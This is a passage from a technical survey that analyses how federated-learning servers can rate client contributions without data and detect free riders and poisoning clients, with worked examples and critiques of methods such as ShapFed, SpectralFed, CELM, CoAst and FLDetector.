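The Taobao model predicted which products users would click on. Free riders got almost no weight when they made up to 30% of clients, and about half as much as honest clients when they made up 50%. On this task, Fed-PCA clearly did better than federated averaging even when every client was honest. Lv and colleagues suggest that real users' records include many useless items, such as accidental clicks, so the amount of data is a poorer guide to its value than it is on MNIST.

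Lv and colleagues also tested honest clients that add noise to protect their privacy. On MNIST, when a quarter of the clients did this, their weights were nearly zero at noise scales of 0.05 or more, and higher with less noise. As the noise increased, Fed-PCA's accuracy hardly changed, while federated averaging's accuracy fell sharply. On Taobao, weights dropped once the noise scale exceeded 0.001. In both experiments, the free riders uploaded pure noise, which is the case the subtraction handles best. They did not test free riders that copy the last aggregate or imitate the pattern of changes across layers.

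## How evenly a last-layer update spreads over the classes

The cosine methods and Fed-PCA treat an update as one long list of numbers. But the last layer of a classifier has a separate row of parameters for each class, so a server can examine what a client changed for each class without having any data.

### What the last layer records

The earlier layers turn an input into a list of numbers called features, $h$. The last layer gives class $c$ the score $w_c \cdot h + b_c$, where $w_c$ is the row of parameters for that class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. With cross-entropy loss, one training step on one example changes the row by

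$$\eta \,(y_c - p_c)\, h$$

Here $y_c$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, and $p_c$ is the model's probability for class $c$. The labelled class's row moves towards the example's features, and every other row moves away from them. A client with no pictures of sevens can therefore only push the row for 7 away from the features of its own pictures.

In fully trained networks, the rows of the last layer point in evenly spaced directions. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of network on seven image datasets well past the point of classifying every training image correctly. The features of all images in a class converged towards a single point. Measured from their overall mean, the class averages became equally long and separated by equal angles, and each row of the last layer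 lined up with its class's average. The network then assigned each image to the class with the nearest average. With $C$ classes, the cosine between two class directions approaches $-1/(C-1)$, which is −0.11 for ten classes and −0.01 for a hundred, so the directions are nearly at right angles.

The theoretical argument for rating clients by their last layers is based on neural collapse, a pattern in the weights of networks trained for hundreds of passes on balanced data. A federated client may make one pass over data from a few classes. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that the pattern starts to appear before the training error reaches zero, which helps the argument somewhat. But *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found several settings in which more collapse on the training data accompanied worse test performance.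 The formula for a single training step is a firmer basis for the ratings because it holds from the first round.

### Cosine similarity class by class

In 2024, Tastan, Fares and colleagues, in *Redefining Contributions*, proposed ShapFed, which compares each client's last layer with the aggregate one class at a time. For client $i$ and class $c$ the score is

$$\Gamma_{i,c} = \cos(\Delta_{i,c}, \Delta_c)$$

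where $\Delta_{i,c}$ is the client's change to the parameters for class $c$ and $\Delta_c$ is the aggregate change. The server smooths these scores over rounds, rescales each to lie between 0 and 1, and averages over the $C$ classes:

$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{c} \frac{1 + \Gamma_{i,c}}{2}$$

It then weights each client in proportion to $\gamma_i$. The rescaling gives useless updates more weight than they deserve, because an update at right angles to the aggregate in every class still gets $\gamma_i = 0.5$. If four clients agreed perfectly with the aggregate and a fifth were at right angles to it, the fifth would have 11% of the total weight.

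In one test, five clients had equal numbers of chest X-rays. The first had only one of the two classes, the fifth had only the other, and the third had both in equal shares. Shapley values computed from validation accuracy ranked the third client highest and the two single-class clients lowest. ShapFed did the same, while CGSV, which takes one cosine over the whole update, gave the fourth client a disproportionately high score. In another test on CIFAR-10, one of four clients had all the images of one class, and the other nine classes were divided evenly. The other three clients correctly scored lowest on the class they lacked, but this has little effect on their overall scores because each class contributes only a tenth.

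ShapFed also rewards clients with different models, each a mixture of the shared model and the client's own:

$$\gamma_i\, x_{\text{shared}} + (1 - \gamma_i)\, x_i$$

On skin photographs from six medical centres, the correlation between clients' standalone accuracy and final accuracy was 0.84 with these mixtures and 0.63 with federated averaging. Part of that increase may result from the method's design, because a low-scoring client keeps more of its own weak model. Tastan and colleagues leave open why cosine similarity in the last layer indicates contribution.

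### The entropy of an update

SpectralFed, which Ukaye and colleagues published in April 2026, doesn't compare clients with one another at all. It measures how evenly a client's last-layer update spreads over different directions. Let $M$ be that update, with one row per class and one column per feature. The server forms the class-by-class matrix

$$A = M M^{\top}$$

whose diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the rows and whose other entries show how far two classes' rows changed together. The eigenvalues of $A$ give the amount of change along directions at right angles to one another. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares $p_1, \dots, p_C$, and the score is their von Neumann entropy:

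$$S = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

With four classes, equal shares of 0.25 give an entropy of 1.39. Shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.59, and a single share of 1 gives 0.

To see why this should track the number of classes a client has, suppose an untrained four-class model gives every class a probability of 0.25. Suppose also that all images of a class have the same feature vector, that the vectors of different classes are at right angles and equally long, and that the client takes one training step on an equal number of images from each class it has.

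| Classes the client has | Shares of the change | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67, 0.33, 0, 0 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.44, 0.44, 0.11, 0 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0 | 1.10 |

Even the client with all four classes has an entropy below $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Labels and predicted probabilities both sum to 1, so the changes $y_c - p_c$ sum to zero over the classes, and one eigenvalue is always zero. With plain gradient descent and cross-entropy loss, the entropy of a trained update therefore cannot exceed $\ln(C-1)$.

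SpectralFed smooths the entropy with a running average that keeps 90% of the old value each round, and weights clients in proportion to the result. Ukaye and colleagues argue that this can be fair to clients with minority labels, whereas scoring clients by similarity to the average penalises them. Entropy does avoid penalising these clients for being different, but it depends on how many classes a client has, not on whether other clients have them. In the example, a client with a single rare class gets a weight of zero.

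### Combining entropy with direction

Entropy is less useful when all clients have the same balanced classes but different amounts of data. Ukaye and colleagues therefore built a second method, SpectralFuse, which uses a Kalman filter to combine entropy with ShapFed's class-by-class cosine. A Kalman filter is a standard way to estimate a hidden quantity as it changes. It combines a prediction with noisy measurements, giving more weight to the more reliable measurements.

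The hidden quantity is the client's contribution, and the prediction is that it has not changed since the last round. The two measurements are the client's entropy and its average cosine, each divided by the total over all clients. The server has no way to know how accurate either measurement is, so it uses stability instead. It computes the rank correlation $\rho$ between the filter's previous scores and each new set of measurements, and sets that measurement's error variance to

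$$1 - \rho + 0.001$$

If the correlation with the previous scores is 0.9 for the entropy ranking and 0.5 for the cosine ranking, the variances are 0.101 and 0.501, so entropy counts about five times as much as cosine. With these correlations and the published settings, the filter eventually moves a client's score about 3% of the way towards the new measurements each round.

The filter gives more weight to the steadier measurement, which may be the less accurate one. In one run on CIFAR-10, the entropy ranking fluctuated between rounds 50 and 150, so the filter shifted its weight to the cosine, although the cosine had the lower correlation with standalone accuracy. Ukaye and colleagues point out this weakness in their supplement. The method is also somewhat circular, because the filter compares both measurements with scores shaped by the one that dominated earlier rounds.

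### Correlation with standalone accuracy

Ukaye and colleagues tested the methods with five clients on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, six on FedISIC (the skin photographs, divided by medical centre) and 100 on FEMNIST (handwriting, divided by writer). They correlated the clients' weights with the clients' standalone accuracy, averaging over five runs for CIFAR-10 and three for the other datasets. A Dirichlet split divides each class among the clients in random proportions, and a smaller $\alpha$ makes those proportions more uneven.

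| Data | What differs between clients | CGSV | ShapFed | SpectralFed | SpectralFuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Number of classes | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| | Classes and amount | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| | Amount only | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| | Dirichlet, α = 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| | Dirichlet, α = 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | Number of classes | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
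| | Classes and amount | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| | Amount only | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| | Dirichlet, α = 0.1 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| | Dirichlet, α = 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| FEMNIST | Natural division | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| FedISIC | Natural division | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

SpectralFuse did best on nearly all the artificial splits, and CGSV did badly on CIFAR-100. But ShapFed came first on the two datasets with natural divisions, though only narrowly on FEMNIST. FEMNIST is also the only test with more than six clients, and no method got far above 0.4 there. With only five clients, high correlations are more likely to arise by chance. Two unrelated sets of five normally distributed numbers have a correlation beyond ±0.88 about one time in twenty. The results for CIFAR-100 with α = 0.1 were also unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.24 for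 CGSV and 0.61 for ShapFed.

Weights that closely tracked standalone accuracy did not reliably improve the shared model. Outside FedISIC, SpectralFed's accuracy ranged from 1.9 points below equal weighting to 2.4 points above it. The largest loss came on the CIFAR-10 split with α = 0.01, where SpectralFed reached 65.2% and equal weighting 67.1%, even though SpectralFed's weights had a correlation of 0.97 with standalone accuracy. On such an uneven split, a client that does badly alone may still be the main source of examples for some class. Ukaye and colleagues suggest two other reasons for the modest gains: every client receives the same full model, and the method leaves local training unchanged.

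The largest gain was on FedISIC, where balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally, rose from 51.3% to 55.6%. But in a later paper from the same group, equal weighting reached 61.3% on FedISIC with the same pretrained network and different training settings, including a higher learning rate. The change of settings therefore raised balanced accuracy by 10 points, compared with 4.3 points for the entropy weights.

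### Random noise scores higher than training

A client can get a high entropy without any data. If it fills its last-layer update with independent random numbers, the changes spread almost evenly in all directions. Physicists worked out the average entropy of such matrices for quantum systems. For $m$ rows and $n$ columns, with $n$ at least as large as $m$ and both large, *Average Entropy of a Subsystem* gives approximately

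$$\ln m - \frac{m}{2n}$$

and *Entanglement in random pure states* (2011) extends this to matrices of real numbers. For ten classes and 512 features the result is about 2.29, close to the maximum of $\ln 10 = 2.30$. An honest client trained by plain gradient descent cannot exceed $\ln 9 = 2.20$. The client that uploads noise would therefore get a larger weight under SpectralFed than any honest client, including one with plentiful, perfectly balanced data. The size of the noise makes no difference, because the shares always add up to 1.

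Entropy usually has the opposite interpretation in work on network weights. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats maximum entropy as a sign of a random matrix and lower entropy as a sign of structure. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, the entropy of one hidden layer, scaled to a maximum of 1, fell from about 0.92 to just below 0.91. The measurements are of weights, not updates, but they show why high entropy alone is poor evidence of learning.

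Ukaye and colleagues tested a free rider that trained on a very small amount of data, which it duplicated to match the other clients' average dataset size. One of five clients behaved this way in each of five runs on CIFAR-10, and both methods identified it with high accuracy in the middle and later rounds. Duplicating data is a realistic way to cheat a server that pays by sample count, but the resulting update should have low entropy if the few images cover few classes. For clients that don't train at all, Ukaye and colleagues propose checking the norm of the update. That would catch an update of zeros, but a client that uploads random noise, which they did not test, can scale it to any norm.

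SpectralFuse should resist noise better, since a random update has almost no similarity to the other clients' updates. How much better depends on the filter. It favors clients whose entropy ranking is steady, and a noise client would rank at the top every round.

### The scaling used in the implementation

The published code does not compute quite the entropy defined above. Ukaye and colleagues used a tool called WeightWatcher, which by their description divides $A$ by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, instead of by the sum of its eigenvalues. They call the two results equivalent up to a scaling factor. But the factor depends on the client. With $q = \sqrt{\sum_j p_j^2}$, the implemented score is

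$$S' = \frac{S + \ln q}{q}$$

and $q$ is larger when the shares are more concentrated.

| Shares | Entropy $S$ | Implemented score $S'$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 0.48, 0.44, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The last two rows change places. Weights can change much more than ranks. If a client's change spreads equally over $k$ directions, $S$ is $\ln k$ but $S'$ is $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{k}\,\ln k$. A client with ten equal directions therefore gets 7.4 times the weight of a client with two under $S'$, compared with 3.3 times under $S$. If the description of the tool is right, the reported correlations and accuracies were obtained with the implemented score. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* uses a third definition of matrix entropy, in which the shares sum to 1 and the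 result is divided by the logarithm of the matrix's rank. By that definition, two equal directions and ten equal directions both score 1 if all other eigenvalues are zero.

### Searching for inputs that each model recognises

In May 2026, Ukaye and colleagues published a different approach, contribution estimation from logit maximisation (CELM). A logit is the score that the last layer gives a class before the model turns scores into probabilities. The idea is that a model trained on plenty of sevens should be able to give some input a very high score for 7, and the server can look for that input itself:

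1. For each client's model and each class, the server starts from a random image and adjusts its pixels in 200 steps to raise the class's logit, with a penalty on large pixel values.
2. It does the same with the previous global model, averages the final logits over all classes, and subtracts this baseline from each client's logits. Negative results become zero. What remains is the evidence $q_{i,c}$ that client $i$ knows class $c$.
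3. It divides the evidence for each class among the clients and averages over the $C$ classes:

$$\hat{c}_i = \frac{1}{C} \sum_c \frac{q_{i,c}}{\sum_j q_{j,c}}$$

The server does this only in the first 5% of rounds and then freezes the weights, because later every client starts from a global model already trained on all the classes. During this warm-up, the clients keep their own last layers and share only the rest of the network, which preserves the differences between them.

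Dividing each class among the clients gives more credit for rare classes, which entropy cannot do. In the earlier example, clients A and B both have the digits 0 to 6, and client C has the digits 7 to 9. Suppose that ShapFed's cosine is 1 for each class a client has and 0 for the others, that each update spreads equally over the client's own classes, and that CELM's evidence is equal for all the classes a client has and zero for the others.

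| | Client A | Client B | Client C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value for accuracy | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| ShapFed | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| SpectralFed, entropy as defined | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| SpectralFed, implemented score | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| CELM | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

CELM reproduces the Shapley values exactly in this example because both split the credit for each digit equally among the clients that have it, but real evidence scores are less regular than the ones used here.

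CELM gave the most accurate shared model on all five non-IID splits of CIFAR-10, though its smallest lead was 0.2 points. When clients had equal amounts of data but different numbers of classes, it reached 59.1%, compared with 56.8% for equal weighting. On FedISIC it reached 70.2%, compared with 61.3% for equal weighting and 62.6% for a method that uses validation data. The gains were smaller on a set of handwritten characters with 47 classes. Ukaye and colleagues did not compare CELM with SpectralFed or SpectralFuse.

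CELM's clearest gain is on rare classes. In a CIFAR-10 split with a Maverick, a client holding classes that the other clients barely have, CELM reached 61.2% accuracy on the rare classes, compared with 40.0% for equal weights, 38.2% for ShapFed and zero for CGSV. Some of this gain may come from letting clients keep their own last layers during the warm-up, which the other methods don't do. The published ablations vary the warm-up length and search settings but don't isolate this effect.

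CELM also separated "free riders" from other clients perfectly in the paper's tests, even with a Maverick present. In that setting, CGSV mostly ranked the two groups in the wrong order on CIFAR-10, but not on FMNIST. These free riders were clients with a few classes that everyone else had too. They are more like a version of client B with less data than a client that makes up its updates, so the test shows that CELM can detect redundancy.

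CELM takes much more computation than an entropy score. With five clients, ten classes and 200 rounds, the server runs 120,000 optimisation steps on images during the warm-up, including those for the global model. SpectralFed needs only the eigenvalues of a ten-by-ten matrix for each client, and all its server-side calculations together took 53 milliseconds per round on FedISIC. CELM's scores also depend on how confident the clients' models are. Doubling all the parameters of a last layer doubles every logit and raises the evidence for every class, without changing any predictions. Ukaye and colleagues acknowledge that badly calibrated models can distort the scores, and they assume that no client is trying to distort them.

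The evidence scores also reveal roughly how each client's data is divided among the classes. On one CIFAR-10 split, the class mixes that CELM inferred had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.145 from the true ones, where 0 means identical, compared with 0.646 for a guess that all classes were equally common. The images the search produced looked like abstract patterns, not training pictures. But if the clients are hospitals, the server could estimate how often each diagnosis occurs at each one, which the hospitals may not have meant to share.

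## Following a client across rounds

Most of the scores described so far come from a single round, so they depend partly on chance. Some methods smooth the scores across rounds, as RFFL does with its running reputation and SpectralFuse with its filter. Others compare a client's update with the direction training took afterwards or with the client's earlier uploads.

### Noise and unequal participation

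Suppose two clients' true scores differ by 0.1, and batch sampling adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each score in every round. Scores from a single round rank the worse client first 24% of the time, and scores averaged over ten rounds do so 1.3% of the time. Averaging doesn't remove errors that recur in every round, such as a low score given to a client because its data is rare.

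Adding up scores causes a different problem. It favors clients that take part early, because update norms shrink as training converges. In the earlier example with one parameter, where every client has its optimum at 1, the norms add up to 1 over a long run. A client that takes part only in rounds 1 to 3 gets a total of 0.79, while a client with the same data that takes part in the 17 rounds from 4 to 20 gets 0.21.

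The server can divide each score by the total for its round, so that late rounds count as much as early ones. If ten identical clients train in each round, each gets 0.1 per round, and the two clients above end up with 0.3 and 1.7. The sum favours whoever took part more often. Averaging over the rounds a client took part in gives both 0.1, but it still gives full weight to late rounds, in which updates may mostly reflect noise or disagreement between clients.

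Shapley values computed round by round have the same difficulty even when the server has test data. Soltani and colleagues describe a version, the federated Shapley value, that gives clients no credit for rounds in which the server didn't select them, so clients with identical data can receive different credit. A later method puts the scores in a table of rounds and groups of clients, and estimates the missing entries from the known ones.

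Whether early rounds should count more depends on the purpose of the rating. Soltani and colleagues note that data used early affect the model's performance more than data used at the end, and the federated Shapley value is meant to capture this. That may be a reason to pay early participants more if they chose when to join. If the server picked them at random, a plain sum mostly rewards luck. A running average favors recent rounds instead. With RFFL's setting, which keeps 95% of the old value at each update, a round's influence halves about every 14 rounds.

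### Progress along the line to the final model

Zhang, Wu and Pan (2021), in *Incentive Mechanism for Horizontal Federated Learning Based on Reputation and Reverse Auction*, rate clients by how far they moved towards the model that training eventually produced. According to Soltani and colleagues, the server records all local models and the global model in every round. After the last round, $T$, it draws a line from the initial global model $x_0$ to the final one $x_T$. It projects each client's movement onto this line, multiplies the result by the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them, and adds up the rounds:

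$$c_i = \sum_t (\Delta_{t,i} \cdot v)\, |\cos(\Delta_{t,i}, v)|, \qquad v = \frac{x_T - x_0}{\|x_T - x_0\|}$$

Suppose the line runs along the first axis. The update (1, 0) has a projection of 1 and a cosine of 1, so it scores 1. The update (1, 1) has the same projection, but its cosine is 0.71, so it scores 0.71. The update (0, 1) scores 0, and (−1, 0) scores −1. Length still affects the score, so (2, 2) scores 1.41, more than (1, 0), even though (1, 0) points directly along the line. The score therefore keeps the bias towards early rounds, when updates are long.

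Without the cosine, the projections would have a convenient property. In federated averaging, the weighted updates of all rounds add up to the whole movement of the global model. If the weights $p_i$ sum to 1 in each round, then

$$\sum_t \sum_i p_i\, \Delta_{t,i} \cdot v = (x_T - x_0) \cdot v = \|x_T - x_0\|$$

Each client's weighted projections would therefore add up to its exact share of the distance covered. Multiplying by the cosine penalizes sideways movement, but the total is then no longer an exact share.

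The score can undervalue or favour a client with rare data, depending on how long training lasts. Suppose the data of clients A and B affect only the first of two parameters, client C's data affect only the second, and every optimum is at 1. Training starts at (0, 0), each client takes five steps per round at a learning rate of 0.1, and the server averages the updates equally. Scaled to sum to 1, the scores are:

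| Rounds of training | A and B, each | C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.27 | 0.46 |

At first the global model moves mainly in the direction that A and B share. Only one of the three clients, C, moves the second parameter, so that parameter approaches its optimum more slowly and C's updates stay large for longer. The final model reflects C's data as much as the others'. But if the server had excluded C from the average, as RFFL might, the line would run along the first axis and C would score zero in every round. The same data can therefore score very differently under another aggregation rule.

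The server cannot calculate the score until training ends, because the score depends on the final model. That is acceptable if the server uses the score to pay clients or to choose them for a later task, but not if it uses the score to select them during training. The server also has to store the updates, which take up about 6.7 gigabytes for the digit-recognition network with 1,663,370 parameters, given ten clients, 100 rounds and four bytes per number. The 2021 work also tests local models on a validation set at the server, so the method as a whole is not data-free.

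### Agreement with the next few rounds

In *CoAst* (2024), Wu, Zhang and colleagues compare each client's update with the global model's movement over the next few rounds, so they don't have to wait for the end of training. They assume that the global model usually improves over these rounds, so a client whose update moved the same way probably helped. The update in round $t$ and the later movement come from different batches, which reduces the effect of chance. Unlike in CGSV, the movement used for comparison doesn't include the client's own update from round $t$.

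CoAst first discards most of each update. In every layer, the server keeps the 10% of changes with the largest absolute values, replaces each with its sign, and sets the rest to zero. This gives a vector $s_{t,i}$ of ones, minus ones and zeros. The server builds a simplified local model from it and averages these models over the $n$ clients:

$$\tilde{x}_{t,i} = x_t + \alpha\, s_{t,i}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \frac{\alpha}{n} \sum_i s_{t,i}$$

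with $\alpha = 0.02$ in the main experiments. The average is in effect a vote on whether each parameter should go up or down. After $k$ more rounds, the server computes the global movement $U_t = x_{t+1+k} - x_{t+1}$ and gives the client the score

$$c_{t,i} = \sum_h \operatorname{sgn}(\tilde{x}_{t,i,h})\, \operatorname{sgn}(U_{t,h})$$

where $h$ runs over the parameters. The client's contribution is the sum of its scores over all rounds. Since the score uses only signs, it doesn't shrink along with the updates. The final $k$ rounds have too few later rounds for a full comparison.

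The problem with the published formula is that it uses the sign of the local parameter instead of the sign of the change. If a parameter is at 0.5 and one client votes to raise it while another votes to lower it, their simplified parameters are 0.52 and 0.48. Both are positive, so the two clients get the same score for opposite votes. Replacing $\tilde{x}_{t,i}$ with $s_{t,i}$ would fix this, and it fits Wu and colleagues' explanation that the signs of the changes matter most.

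They tested CoAst on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, another set of photographs, using three small image networks in four combinations of dataset and network. Five clients received random parts of the training images, so their class mixes were alike. The clients differed in the number of images, or in how much noise, blur or masking the experimenters had added. Wu and colleagues took the order of these amounts as the true order of contribution and measured each method's rank correlation with it, using $k = 2$ for CoAst. The table gives averages over the four combinations:

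| What differs between clients | Shapley, with validation data | Fed-PCA | CGSV | CoAst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 0.78 | −0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.98 | −0.08 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Blur | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Masking | 0.78 | −0.03 | −0.40 | 0.90 |

Over all 16 cases, the average correlation with the assumed order was 0.90 for CoAst, 0.88 for the Shapley method, 0.29 for CGSV and −0.04 for Fed-PCA, which rewards agreement beyond chance. With five clients, however, swapping two neighbours in the ranking is enough to lower the correlation from 1 to 0.9. The assumed order may also be wrong in places, since the Shapley method, which measured accuracy directly, had a correlation of only 0.10 with it on masked STL-10 images.

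Wu and colleagues attribute the weakness of older data-free methods to randomness within single rounds, but their results suggest another cause as well. In a test with ten clients and masked images, CGSV had a correlation of −0.96, while CoAst had 0.92. Random errors would bring the correlation close to zero, so CGSV must have systematically given higher ratings to clients with more heavily masked images, and smoothing over more rounds would not have corrected that.

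The number of later rounds made little difference. The average correlation was 0.88 with one later round, 0.90 with two, 0.93 with five and 0.84 with ten. Discarding small changes mattered more. When the server kept every change at its full size, the average fell to 0.64. When it kept the signs of the largest 20% instead of the largest 10%, the average fell to 0.71, and the correlation for blurred images dropped from 0.70 to zero. A server can't find the right percentage without knowing its clients' true contributions.

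CoAst also changes the model that the clients are training, because the server averages the simplified local models. Wu and colleagues write that it doesn't, but they report that this slows convergence. After 100 rounds, accuracy was lower than with ordinary training in three of the four combinations, by up to 5.9 points. After 200 rounds it was higher in two of them.

The experiments assume honest clients that take part in every round, and none had rare classes. If only C changes a parameter, the parameter moves in C's direction, and C's later changes agree with that movement. But in the last layer, A and B push the rows for 7, 8 and 9 away from the features of their own pictures, so they could outvote C two to one on those rows.

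### Predicting a client's next update

Consistency checks compare a client with its own past. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, start from the fact that an honest client's gradient changes in a predictable way when the global model moves. They assume that each client computes one gradient on all its data and uploads it. The change in the gradient is then the movement of the global model multiplied by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, averaged along the way. The server predicts client $i$'s gradient as

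$$\hat{g}_{t,i} = g_{t-1,i} + \hat{H}_t\, (x_t - x_{t-1})$$

The server cannot compute the Hessian, so it estimates $\hat{H}_t$ from the last ten changes in the global model and in the aggregate gradient. It does this with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation technique that avoids storing the full matrix. The server uses the same estimate for every client.

The distance $d_{t,i}$ between the predicted and uploaded gradients shows how inconsistent a client is. The server divides it by the total over all clients, so that rounds count equally, and averages the last ten rounds:

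$$\text{suspicion}_{t,i} = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{r=0}^{9} \frac{d_{t-r,i}}{\sum_j d_{t-r,j}}$$

It then tests whether the suspicion scores form more than one cluster. If they do, it splits the clients into two groups, removes the group with the higher average score and restarts training with the remaining clients. The check normally begins in round 50, because the early rounds are unstable.

The one-parameter example shows what this detects. A client whose optimum is at $c$ has gradient $x - c$ and Hessian 1. Suppose the global parameter moves from 0 to 0.41 and the server knows the Hessian exactly.

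| Client | Previous upload | Prediction | New upload | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, optimum at 1 | −1 | −0.59 | −0.59 | 0 |
| Wrong labels, optimum at −3 | 3 | 3.41 | 3.41 | 0 |
| Optimum at 1, reverses its gradient | 1 | 1.41 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Optimum at 1, adds 2 to its gradient | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |

The client with wrong labels is perfectly consistent because it follows the training algorithm on bad data. The attacker that adds the same number to every gradient is perfectly consistent too. Consistency therefore doesn't measure the quality of a client's data. If clients train on small batches, scoring them on consistency can penalise good data, because an honest client whose gradients vary more from batch to batch is harder to predict.

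### How well FLDetector found attackers

Zhang and colleagues used 100 clients for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 300 for FEMNIST. All clients took part in every round, and 28% were malicious. One of the four attacks was meant to lower the model's overall accuracy. The other three were backdoors, which make the model give a chosen answer whenever an input contains a trigger, such as a small patch. In the scaling attack, malicious clients multiply their updates by 100. In the distributed backdoor attack, each group of malicious clients uses only part of the trigger. In the A Little Is Enough attack, malicious clients keep their updates within a range that robust aggregation rules accept.

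The comparison included a version that ignores consistency and uses update norms as the distances. On FEMNIST, the share of clients that each version classified correctly was:

| Attack | Norm only, averaging | Norm only, median | FLDetector, averaging | FLDetector, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General damage | 0.72 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scaling | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Distributed backdoor | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
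| A Little Is Enough | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The server combined gradients either by averaging them or by taking the median value for each parameter. Using only norms to detect attackers worked fairly well against those that enlarge their updates. Against the A Little Is Enough attack, it missed every attacker under both rules and flagged about nine in ten honest clients. Predicting that a client would repeat its last gradient was also unreliable, with accuracy between 0.07 and 0.98 on FEMNIST, while a server that flagged nobody would score 0.72. Honest gradients change as the model changes, and the Hessian term accounts for that.

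FLDetector did better when the server used a robust aggregation rule. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because attackers distort a plain average, which makes the Hessian estimate less accurate. The rule also determined how much harm a missed attacker could do. With the median on CIFAR-10, removing the flagged clients cut the success rate of the A Little Is Enough attack from 95.2% to 1.8%. With plain averaging on MNIST, the scaling attack still succeeded 99.6% of the time after the removal, because even one remaining attacker can implant a backdoor.

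Accuracy fell as clients' data became more non-IID or the number of attackers grew. On CIFAR-10, it began to fall at about 20 malicious clients in 100 for A Little Is Enough and at about 30 for the general attack. A theorem guarantees that honest clients have lower expected suspicion, but only for IID data, plain averaging, a small learning rate and attackers that reverse their gradients. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) later tested FLDetector and found that it often failed to identify malicious clients accurately, which the paper attributes to non-IID data.

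Using one Hessian estimate for all clients is a likely weakness, because clients with different data have different Hessians. *FedRecover* (2022), which predicts client updates to repair a model after an attack, found that a shared estimate could leave the repaired model close to random guessing. Detection needs less precision, since honest clients only have to be more predictable than attackers. But an honest client with unusual data will still tend to have a larger prediction error than others.

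### Newer uses of a client's history

Several methods compare uploads with history without estimating a Hessian. *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (2023) compares each client's model with that client's earlier accepted models and the last global model to detect clients that turn malicious. *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (2022) uses a short and a long history of each client's gradients to distinguish malicious clients from unreliable ones, which are honest but have some low-quality data. Weight evolving frequency, which tracks how often parameters change during local training, is used mainly to detect free riders.

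*STAR-FL* (Tabassum and Wu, 2026) keeps a moving average of each client's updates and computes the cosine between that average and the client's current update. It then groups clients by their cosines and treats the smaller group as malicious. The published algorithm adds the current update to the average before comparing the two, which makes any client look more consistent than it is. The attackers in the paper poison their data only every third round, so their behaviour changes between rounds. An attacker that poisoned its data every round could look consistent.

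STAR-FL therefore also compares clients within a round. It divides the last-layer updates into two clusters and flags the one whose members are more alike, on the grounds that attackers share a goal while honest clients have diverse data. Like FoolsGold, this test could flag honest clients with nearly identical data. The paper's text and algorithm combine the two tests differently. In the text, the server removes updates that both tests flag, but in the algorithm it keeps only clients that both tests clear, which excludes more honest clients.

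*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) instead follows the training loss each client reports from round to round. The server doesn't need to inspect updates, but it has to trust the reported losses.

### Clients that rarely take part

All methods that compare a client with its own past need enough past uploads from that client. *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (Behfar and Mortier, 2026) calculates how often a client has too few. If a client joins each of $T$ rounds with probability $q$, its number of uploads follows a binomial distribution. With 100 rounds and $q = 0.1$, a client has a 45% chance of making fewer than ten uploads. With $q = 0.05$, the chance is 97%.

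The number of uploads that a test needs depends on the noise. To detect a constant bias of length $\|b\|$ in updates with noise variance $\sigma^2$, Behfar and Mortier require at least

$$\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\, \sigma^2}{\|b\|^2}$$

observations, where the $z$ values come from the normal distribution, $\alpha$ is the accepted rate of false alarms and $\beta$ the rate of missed attacks. With 5% false alarms and 20% missed attacks, that is 8 uploads if the noise is as large as the bias, and 32 if it is twice as large. A phone that takes part once will never provide them. FLDetector has a further difficulty with gaps, because it would have to predict across all the rounds since the client's last upload.

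Behfar and Mortier propose training several models on different groups of clients and looking for a model that diverges from the others. They measure this divergence partly on a shared validation set, so the method doesn't suit a server without data.

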